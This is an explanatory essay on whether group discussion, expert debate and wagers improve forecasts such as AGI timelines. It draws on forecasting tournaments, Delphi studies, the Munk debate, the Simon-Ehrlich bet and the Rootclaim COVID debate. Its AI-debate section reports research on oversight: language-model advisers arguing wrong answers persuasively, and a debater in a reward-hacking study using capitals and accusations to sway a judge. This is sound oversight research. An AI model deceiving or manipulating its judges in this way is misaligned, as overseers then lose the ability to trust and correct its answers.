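In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament with questions whose answers nobody could look up. The Good Judgment Project, a team of academics, entered it and ran experiments on its own volunteers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the volunteers forecast 199 events over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree.

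In its first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to different conditions. Some worked alone. Others worked alone but saw how everyone's forecasts were distributed. A third group worked in teams of up to 25 that exchanged news, reasons and criticism on a website. Some people in each condition also had about 45 minutes of training in probability or in thinking through scenarios. The table gives average Brier scores at three points while questions were open, for questions open at least a month. The project summed the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those from the single squared error used earlier.

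| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but saw others' forecasts, untrained | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in teams, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

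Teams did better than people working alone in both years. In the first year, the untrained teams' scores, where lower is better, were 5% lower in the first week of a question and 29% lower in the last. In the second year the figures were 17% and 38%. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* put the overall gain at about 10%. Team members who posted more comments also tended to be more accurate, and the researchers credited sharing information and discussing reasons. The larger gain near the end of a question suggests that teams were especially good at sharing fresh news about whether an event was about to happen, which forecasters asked about 2050 don't have.

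Members of a team could also make the same mistake. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. The trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

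The experiment did not isolate the effect of discussion, because team members also received extra instruction in weighing evidence and giving constructive criticism. The scores were averages over individual forecasters, so they show that people in teams forecast better, but not that a team's average forecast beats the average forecast of the same number of people who never spoke to each other. The example of the four forecasters shows that one can be true without the other. *Forecasting Tournaments*, another article about the project, attributes the project's success in beating the simple average of the crowd to a combination of training, teams, prediction markets, the selection of top performers and better algorithms.

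The superforecasters' scores are even harder to attribute to discussion. The project chose these 60 people because they had been the most accurate in the first year, and they also updated far more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

Critics have also questioned the main result. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the same data with item response theory, which estimates a person's ability from their pattern of answers. After adding controls for other variables, it found that the effects of teams and training on ability shrank, largely disappeared or in some cases reversed. Since the project assigned people at random, its teams are unlikely to have started with much better forecasters. The dispute is over whether teamwork improved their judgment or changed how they played the tournament. Forecasters could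 choose which questions to answer and when, and teams attempted fewer of them. Mellers and colleagues had checked whether the team effect came from making first forecasts later, with more information, or from updating more often, and the effect remained in both checks. The tournament is still the best evidence that discussion helps with real forecasts, but how much it improves judgment is uncertain.

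### Anonymous rounds with feedback

The Delphi method is designed to keep the information in a discussion while removing the pressure to conform. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends them a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and they answer again. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the median or another average as the group's forecast. *Delphi technique* (McKiernan, 2007) reports that forecasters first used the method for technology up to 30 years ahead, including automation, so its original purpose was close to forecasting AGI.

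Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups outperformed the plain average of people who did not interact in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, did worse in one and tied in two. These counts don't measure the size of the differences. The reviewers found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

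Rowe (2001) warned that researchers used simplified laboratory versions of Delphi with different panelists and feedback, so it is uncertain how far any one result generalises. The kind of feedback could explain why Delphi often helped while the participants in the Lorenz experiment gained nothing as a group. Those participants saw only numbers, which they could copy but not check, whereas a Delphi panelist who also sees a reason can judge whether it is good.

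There is less evidence about real forecasts. McKiernan reports one case in which Delphi forecasts of a new product's sales over two years were off by 4–5%, compared with 10–15% for quantitative methods and about 20% for unstructured forecasts. Two years is longer than most questions in the tournament lasted, but one product's sales give little reason to trust a 30-year forecast of technology.

A public debate reverses most of Delphi's rules. The audience knows who is speaking, hears famous and confident speakers along with everyone else, and sees who changes position. Organisers could still collect anonymous forecasts before and after the event.

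### Language models that confer before forecasting

Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, which can answer hundreds of questions quickly and have no reputation to protect. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), Schneider and Schramm used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three models made separate forecasts, then each received the forecasts and reasons of all three and could revise its own. The researchers compared the median forecast before and after this exchange.

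Forecasts were scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. In groups made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, all with the same background information, log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481 after discussion. This gain of about 4% is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. When each model had different information, the gain was about as large but not statistically significant. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

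Even the one significant result would not pass a standard correction for multiple tests. Schneider and Schramm ran four such comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, and this result had a p-value of 0.017, above the corrected threshold of 0.0125. They also wanted to test whether models forecast better after sharing information, but the extra information they gave the models did not improve forecasts in the first place.

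Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, allowed a longer exchange. They asked three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to predict the group winners and knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup before each tournament round began. In groups of three, the models exchanged up to ten rounds of short messages until they agreed on a winner and a probability. The average of four agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of 12 separate ones on 31 of the 44 questions. Its accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from that of prices on Polymarket, a betting site whose users had far more recent news than the models.

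However, the average of the Google model's separate forecasts was more accurate than the groups' agreed forecasts. Nobody could have known in advance to rely on that model, since it had been the weakest of the three on two of the study's other tasks. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar, seeing one another's numbers improved their estimates, but conversation improved them more. Copies of the same model gained nothing from conferring, either in that task or in reviewing scientific papers.

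When the models came from different companies, conferring beat simple averaging in both forecasting studies, though only by a small margin in one. Copies of one model probably share most of their errors, so they have little to correct in each other. But the models did not take opposing sides in either study. Schneider and Schramm told theirs to compare and combine perspectives, while Barrera-Lemarchand and his co-authors told theirs to try to reach consensus. The results support cooperative exchange between different forecasters but do not show whether an adversarial debate would do as well.

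### What carries over to AI timelines

Questions in the Good Judgment tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Forecasters saw their scores, learned from their mistakes and tried again. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 can't be scored for years, and no forecaster has a track record on earlier questions of the same kind. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity, a subject closer to AGI timelines, but the tournament's long-range questions remain open.

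Timeline forecasters may also have correlated errors before any discussion. Many rely on METR's measurements, so if the test tasks overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, their forecasts will all tend to be too early. All five groups in the 80,000 Hours review shortened their estimates, which could be because of new evidence or because they influenced one another. Given the evidence about mixed and identical models, Kokotajlo would probably learn more from someone who distrusts METR's tasks than from a colleague who estimates coding uplift the same way he does.

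Well-known forecasters risk their reputations when they revise a forecast in public, but participants in these experiments did not face that pressure. The people in Buenos Aires answered anonymously, so they lost nothing by abandoning a first guess about the Eiffel Tower. Members of tournament teams wanted good scores, so giving up a bad forecast helped them. The experiments therefore did not test how people reason when their reputations are at risk, nor did they test what an audience that only listens would learn.

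The distinction between correcting an error and copying an answer is the part of these experiments that applies best to public debate. If Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of current coding uplift because an opponent produced better measurements, the debate would have corrected an error, as the useful discussions in the experiments did. But if he and a sceptic both moved towards 2035 because each found the other impressive, their agreement would be no evidence for 2035.

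## What judges and audiences learn from a debate

In most of those experiments, the people who talked also made the forecasts. At a public debate, a few people talk and everyone else has to decide whom to believe. AI safety researchers study such listeners by staging debates on questions with known answers, so they can count how often a judge picks the right side. Organisers of public debates usually ask the audience to vote before and after, which measures how far opinion moved but not whether it moved towards the truth.

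### Judges who lack the debaters' information

AI researchers became interested in judged debates because they expect to lose the ability to check AI systems' work. Companies train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the ratings become useless once people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less knowledgeable human judge. The proposal works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

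*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with people in all the roles. The judge had to answer difficult questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, choosing between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two debaters, who could read the whole story, each defended one of the answers. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as exact. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. For comparison, other judges heard only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

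Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates and in 74% of the sessions with one adviser. They had almost no prior knowledge, since in 91% of debates they began with a probability between 45% and 55%. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were no more accurate with debate than with one adviser. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and, as a lone adviser, at defending a wrong answer.

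In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection and got better results from AI debaters. Their software generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. They also measured how well judges did without any help.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Correct after debate | Correct with one adviser | Correct with no adviser |
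|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured (guessing gives 50%) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured (guessing gives 50%) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and his co-authors also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. This seems to answer the objection that debates reward skill over truth, but only when the opponents are evenly matched. The researchers measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, which were equally skilled, and few public debates are that even.

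Judges still made mistakes even when both debaters were good. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

### Why a passage that both sides can quote helps

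Much of the judges' success came from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues let the debaters argue but not quote, the model judges became less accurate. When the debaters could only quote, the judges did better than when the debaters could do both. The arguments evidently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. A debater with the wrong answer can invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and a judge who has not read the story needs a quotation to detect the invention.

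An opponent also brings up passages that a lone adviser would leave out. In 52% of the mistakes judges made in the human sessions with one adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine kinds of task, some with text hidden from the judge and some without, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and science questions. Judges were generally more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for an assigned answer. On the reading tasks, most judges also did better after a debate than when they answered alone without the article, though they did better still when they could read it. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone.

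Kenton and his co-authors examined 12 logic questions that their best judge got wrong after a debate, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use that point.

Forecasters usually believe the case they make, but the debaters in these experiments argued for an assigned side. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When this AI was the only adviser, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones. Someone who has heard only one sincere forecaster therefore has good reason to hear a critic too.

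A critic helps only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and another criticise it, while a weaker model judged. Debate worked better than a single adviser in three of the five combinations of models they tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the results with quotations, which are easy to check.

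Almost all of these judges' gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra speech helped a weak judge in one experiment, which used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. But the debater also used that speech to put words in bold and capitals and to make accusations against its opponent.

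Listeners can check what debaters quote from METR's measurements or each other's published estimates. They could confirm, for example, that METR measured a lower coding uplift than Kokotajlo assumed. They cannot check in the same way whether uplift will keep doubling until AI can replace a company's engineers, because a forecast about AGI has no hidden passage that contains the answer. For that step they have only the debaters' arguments, and arguments without quotations misled Khan's judges most.

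### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the reading experiments had no reason to care which answer was right, but people who come to a debate about AI often have a view already. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who also had prior views in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true, another argued that it was false, and both could cite reference sources.

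Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single adviser. Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 percentage points from debate. The single adviser did particular harm when it argued for a falsehood to judges who had started with the right answer, about half of whom abandoned it.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing from one adviser. But answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more useful than no opinion.

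*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in which the debaters had no source text that the judges lacked. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether anyone has raised safety concerns about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

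The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. The people who heard a debate happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely anyway. After the sessions they were 57.6% accurate, about 9 points higher than the people who had heard one adviser. Their accuracy was still far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached with certified quotations. The questions were different, so the lack of quotations may explain only part of the gap.

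Combining several judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among small groups of judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. In a separate condition, judges discussed the question after the debate, but their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards). An organiser who wants the audience's best answer might therefore do better to collect private votes straight after the debate than to let people confer first.

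Judges' confidence partly predicted whether they were right. Judges who had just heard a debate answered correctly 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Only about 28% of their answers were that confident.

Listeners who are unsure may be easier to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people of true or false answers. When people had little confidence in their first answer, the models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. They had relatively less success with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth. But confidence was poor protection in general, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The models argued unopposed, so the result shows the risk of hearing only one persuasive speaker, which a debate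 is meant to reduce.

AI judges would be cheaper than people, but an organiser could not assume that hearing a debate would make their answers more accurate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

### The Munk Debate

The audience usually judges public debates. The best-known example about AI is the Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, held in Toronto in June 2023. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Tegmark supported the motion, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Mitchell opposed it.

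Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. The Munk Debates give victory to the side whose share of the vote increases, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won by 3 points although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

The speakers were often answering different questions, so it is hard to tell what the audience had changed its mind about. LeCun argued that there was no existential threat because researchers would solve the safety problems. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that researchers would solve those problems. Both sides could have expected researchers to succeed and still disagreed about whether to call AI a threat.

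The motion also gave no date and named no type of AI, but all four speakers argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would lead to it. They also argued about what governments should do, which is a separate question from whether the danger exists. Mitchell added that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. She could be right even if the motion were true.

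Someone who switched to her side might have decided that language models are a dead end, that engineers will make AI safe, or that present harms deserve more attention. Only the first has much to do with timelines.

### How a small swing can hide large movements

Vote totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. Suppose that 1,000 people voted both times in the same proportions as the Munk audience, so that support fell from 670 to 640. The totals would be the same if only 30 supporters had switched sides or if 200 supporters and 170 opponents had, which is 37% of the audience. At most, all 330 opponents and 360 of the 670 supporters could have switched, which is 69% of the audience.

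If only 30 people moved, the debate had almost no effect. If 370 moved, it had a large effect that mostly cancelled out, perhaps because the two sides were equally persuasive or because many listeners had only weak opinions and would have answered differently on another day.

Debates can change many judges' answers, for better or worse. Rahman and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate. Among judges with mainstream views, 24.1% of answers changed. About 15.5% went from wrong to right and 8.6% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by 6.9 points.

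A small swing can also be due to chance. Suppose 24% of an audience changes sides, and each of these people is equally likely to move in either direction. A swing of at least 3 points either way would then occur nearly half the time in an audience of 200, and about 6% of the time in an audience of 1,000. Organisers can easily get a better picture by linking each person's two votes and publishing how many people moved each way.

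### What predicts a winning swing

Researchers have looked for patterns in audience votes at Intelligence Squared US, a series of debates in which panels of experts argue about current issues. The audience votes for, against or undecided before and after each debate, and the side whose share grows more wins. Both sides can gain by winning over undecided people. If a motion starts with 30% for, 30% against and 40% undecided, and ends with 48% for and 50% against, the opponents win by 2 points because they gained 20 and the supporters gained 18.

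*Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) analysed the 108 debates the series held in the United States between September 2006 and September 2015. In 30% of them, the two sides' changes in support differed by less than 10 points. The study tracked how each side's main ideas spread during the discussion, when speakers answer questions and respond to attacks. Winners tended to spend more of the discussion taking up their opponents' ideas, while losers kept promoting their own.

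This result is mildly encouraging because listeners learn more when speakers answer each other than when they repeat prepared points. But a speaker can answer an opponent skilfully and still be wrong. The study also found that laughter and applause were related to how the audience voted, so the vote partly reflected how much people enjoyed each side.

*Winning on the Merits* (2017) tried to separate the content of arguments from the style of the speakers in 118 debates from the series. The side in favour of the motion won 60 of them, so neither side had a clear advantage. The researchers built a statistical model that estimated how persuasive each topic was and how much features of the speakers' language mattered. It predicted the winner in 74% of debates, compared with 66% for a version that used language alone. The estimates of topic strength helped even in debates on issues new to the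 model.

Content therefore seems to matter as well as delivery, which weakens the claim that debates only reward good speakers. But the model estimated how strong each topic was from which sides had won, so a topic could count as strong because it was well supported or because it appealed to what the audience already believed. Most of the motions concerned politics and policy, where no later event shows which side was right, so these studies could not test whether audiences had moved towards the truth.

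### A vote on when to change speakers

An audience can also vote on how a debate proceeds. In June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, the podcast host Liron Shapira (2026) defended the claim that "godlike" artificial superintelligence is coming soon. Members of the audience challenged him one at a time, and the next challenger took over whenever half the audience raised their flags.

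The first challenger argued that training such a system might need more electrical power than is available, and did not expect it before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon. The flags went up moments later, when the two had found no clear disagreement about the date. Only the third challenger asked at the outset what "soon" meant. Shapira suggested the next ten years, but added that he would still call 2050 "pretty soon". By that definition, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median forecast was 2050, might also count as expecting AGI soon, although the panel was forecasting a less demanding milestone.

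The flags kept the session moving, but they did not show whether people agreed with the claim. People might have raised them because they thought the challenger had lost, because they thought he had made his point, or because they were bored.

### What a win by vote says about the motion

The experiments with known answers give a rough idea of how often the better-supported side wins, and so of how far a win should move a listener. The listener from the earlier example gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by some date. If verdicts on such questions were right 84% of the time whichever side was correct, as they were in the human debates about stories, that listener should move to 69% if the side predicting AGI's arrival won, and to 8% if the other side won.

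If verdicts were right only 58% of the time, about what Carro and colleagues found for individual judges, the listener should move to 37% or 24% after the same results. A listener who moved to 50% or 10% instead would have an expected Brier score of 0.223, which is worse than the 0.21 from ignoring the result. Moving to 37% or 24% would lower the score only to 0.205.

Audience votes on timelines are probably closer to the second case than the first. Listeners cannot check the most important claims against a text, the speakers are rarely equally skilled, and a loosely worded motion lets people vote on different questions. Audience members hear each argument once, while the judges in the Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19 could study written evidence. A large audience reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not of a misconception that most members share.

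No experiment has measured how often audiences pick the right side in a debate about a long-range forecast, so even 58% may be too high. Until one does, a listener has little reason to change a timeline forecast by more than a few percentage points because one side won the vote. An argument the listener has checked could justify a larger change, whichever side made it.

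## Wagers and a judged debate as ways to settle disputes

Two people who disagree can use a wager instead of an audience vote. They write down what would count as winning and bet on the outcome of a future event. If no event is likely to resolve the question, they can bet on the verdict of judges they both accept. People arguing about natural resources tried the first method, and people arguing about the origin of COVID-19 tried the second. Both contests had a clear winner, but neither loser gave up his view.

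### Simon and Ehrlich's bet on metal prices

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought that high prices would lead people to find new supplies and substitutes, which would bring prices down. In 1980 Simon offered Ehrlich a bet on the prices of raw materials and let him choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years.

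Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains the terms. On paper, the two sides bought $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same metals cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. A 24% fall in the price of copper would cost Ehrlich $48. He could lose at most $1,000, since prices cannot fall below zero, but Simon's possible loss had no limit.

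Adjusted for inflation, the prices of all five metals had fallen by 1990, and those of tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60%. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 and, according to Kestenbaum (2014), did not include a note.

Many people took the result as proof that resources were not running out. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) tested that reading by recalculating the wager for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The 1980s were one of his 15 worst periods, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 would have been his best.

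Those 99 periods overlap, so they contain much less evidence than 99 independent ones would. The period from 1900 to 1910 shares nine of its ten years with the next one, and the data amount to only about ten separate decades. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time. Simon could easily have lost, but the figures do not establish that Ehrlich had the better theory.

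Our World in Data looked at each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich would each have won their bet on metal prices about half the time. It still favored Simon's view, because the metals cost about as much as they did in 1900 even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Both men had theories about the long run, but over ten years a recession, a cartel or a war can move prices more than scarcity does.

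One wager is a single noisy observation. Suppose the metals had a 60% chance of becoming cheaper over ten years under Simon's theory and a 35% chance under Ehrlich's. Simon's win would then favour his theory by only 0.60/0.35, or about 1.7 to 1. The size of the fall adds a little evidence, but a fall that large was unusual and was probably partly due to luck whichever theory was right.

Ehrlich did not accept that he had lost the argument. Meadows quotes him as saying that "the bet doesn't mean anything" and that he still expected the metals to eventually become more expensive. He was more worried about the planet's declining ability to absorb human damage, which metal prices do not measure.

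The two sides could not agree on a second wager. Simon offered to raise the stakes to $20,000. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed betting $1,000 on each of 15 trends, including temperature, farmland per person and the number of species. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on how well people lived. He compared their proposal to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' performances. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends as Ehrlich and Schneider worded them, although *Truth Serum* describes an analysis in which later dates and other indicators shift the result in his favour.

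Each man wanted to bet on the measure his own theory treated as important, so choosing the measure was part of the dispute. Forecasters who disagree about AGI have the same difficulty when one wants to bet on test scores and the other on employment. Speaking to Kestenbaum, the historian Paul Sabin wondered whether the bet had helped turn environmental debate into a contest between people who predicted catastrophe and people who said everything would be fine.

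### A debate for $100,000

A bet on the origin of COVID-19 needs judges because there is no known date on which the answer will be revealed. Rootclaim, a group founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, analyses disputed questions with explicit probabilities. It estimates the odds of each explanation before considering the evidence, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. According to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, Rootclaim put the probability of an accidental laboratory leak at 89%.

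Rootclaim offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, with both sides' money held in escrow until the result. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had researched the virus's origin in his own time, accepted. He was more than 90% confident that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, and the stake was a large part of his savings.

Miller and Wilf advertised for judges and agreed on two. Will van Treuren had a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on models of viruses. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. They gave separate verdicts, and each could choose a laboratory origin, a natural origin or no decision.

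The debaters exchanged slides ten days before each of three video sessions. The judges sent written questions, and the debaters responded to the questions and to each other two days before the session. Each session opened with prepared arguments, followed by about three hours for questions. The whole debate lasted about 15 hours.

The first session covered the earliest cases. Miller pointed out that the first confirmed patient sold goods at a Wuhan food market, and that about half of the first 40 known cases were linked to it. Wilf replied that the authorities had looked hardest for cases at the market, and that a crowded, badly ventilated building could have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere.

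In the second session Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, took Wilf's place to argue about the genes of the virus that causes COVID-19. The virus has a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it infect human airways, and its closest known relatives lack one. Deigin noted that researchers in Wuhan and their American partners had proposed in 2018 to add such sites to bat viruses. Miller answered that the proposal had not received funding, that the Wuhan laboratory had no known virus close enough to start from, and that no engineer would have chosen such an odd version of the site.

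The third session was about how much each piece of evidence should count. Both judges ruled for Miller and published their reasons, van Treuren in about 10,000 words and Stansifer in about 30,000.

The table gives estimates of the probability of a laboratory leak from the two debaters and some of the people who followed the dispute.

| Forecaster | Before the debate | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rootclaim | 89% | Higher than before |
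| Miller | Under 10% | Still very low |
| Scott Alexander, the blogger who held the stakes | About 50% | About 10% |
| An online prediction market | About 70% | About 60% |
| Superforecasters, in a separate study | Not measured | 25% |

The superforecasters listed the debate among the ten sources they found especially interesting. The prediction market on the origin moved much less than Alexander's view did. A separate market on who would win the debate began at 70% for Wilf's side and swung towards Miller as the videos came out. Some bettors may have thought Miller was the better debater without thinking he was right, and many people betting on the origin probably never watched the debate.

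### Why the verdict did not end the dispute

Wilf accepted that he had lost the money, but in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) argued that the judges had reached the wrong conclusion because of the way they combined the two sides' numbers. Rootclaim avoids extreme likelihood ratios because any analysis might contain a mistake, so Wilf used a factor of about 20 for the furin cleavage site, though he thought he could have claimed that it had a one-in-a-million chance of arising naturally. Miller, however, argued that a leaked virus had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of first appearing among the market's vendors, since they made up about one in 10,000 of the city's people.

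If a judge took both figures at face value, odds of 10,000 to 1 for a natural origin and 20 to 1 for a leak would combine to 500 to 1 for a natural origin. If Wilf's one-in-a-million figure replaced the 20 to 1, the same evidence would combine to 100 to 1 for a leak. A cautious debater can therefore lose to a bold one by leaving room for error, unless the judge makes the same allowance on both sides.

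The judges said their verdicts did not depend on this arithmetic. Stansifer doubted that the calculation was appropriate, but included one because he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren reasoned both informally and by calculation, and was relieved when the two methods agreed.

Their doubts were reasonable, because the debaters, the judges and two people who had watched each calculated the odds, and the six answers differed by up to a factor of 10²³. Most of that range came from Miller, who had multiplied about 20 small probabilities. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later explained that he had not meant the figure seriously. The judges and the two viewers all favoured a natural origin, but their odds differed by a factor of 50. A factor that large would reduce Rootclaim's 89% probability of a leak to 14%.

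Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the events are independent. Suppose an engineer had a 1-in-10 chance of making one odd choice about the virus and a 1-in-20 chance of making another. The chance of both is 1 in 200 only if making the first does not make the second more likely. A sceptic about AGI might make the same mistake by listing ten things that must all happen before it arrives, giving each an 80% chance, and concluding that its probability is 11%, even though one advance in AI might achieve several of them at once.

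Wilf also thought Miller's skill had mattered too much. Miller knew the studies in detail and often had slides ready to answer an objection. In his closing argument, Wilf said Miller probably knew more about the virus's origins than anyone. Wilf wanted any future debate to be written, with more chances to learn what the judges were thinking. A written debate would reduce the advantage of a good memory, but not the advantage of having done more research.

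Even so, a listener could learn much more from this debate than from an audience vote. Both sides had accepted the judges, who knew enough biology and mathematics to follow technical claims. The debaters had time to check each other's evidence before every session, and the judges could question them for hours. The judges also gave written reasons, so a reader who disagreed could find the step they disputed. Finding suitable judges can be hard, however. Rootclaim's similar wager with Steve Kirsch, an opponent of COVID vaccines, had been stuck on that problem for a year.

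Two verdicts are still little evidence. Before the debate, Miller thought each judge had a 20% chance of ruling against him, and he calculated a 4% chance that both would if their decisions were independent. But the judges heard the same speakers and read the same material, so one misleading argument could have persuaded both. Nobody knows how accurate judges are on a question like this one. If each was right 84% of the time, as in the human debates about stories, and their errors were independent, their agreement would favour Miller's side by about 28 to 1. If they always made the same errors, it would favour his side by only about 5 to 1.

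Wilf's *COVID origins debate* (April 2024) is a long reply to Alexander, who had written about the verdict. Weissman (August 2026) was still arguing that the market could not be the source, because cases had probably become widespread before anyone connected with it fell ill. Kerrissey and Tofel (2025), in *Evidence and Echoes*, describe a "highly toxic" controversy that lasted more than five years. In their account, reasonable disagreement quickly gave way to a dominant view that the virus had a natural origin, and people later widely accepted that a laboratory origin was quite possible.

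Both sides of Simon's wager accepted the prices that settled it. The Rootclaim debate was decided by two judges' opinions, so anyone who thought the judges had reasoned badly could keep their earlier view. A judged debate about AGI would have this weakness only until events tested the forecasts.

### Three wagers on what AI will do

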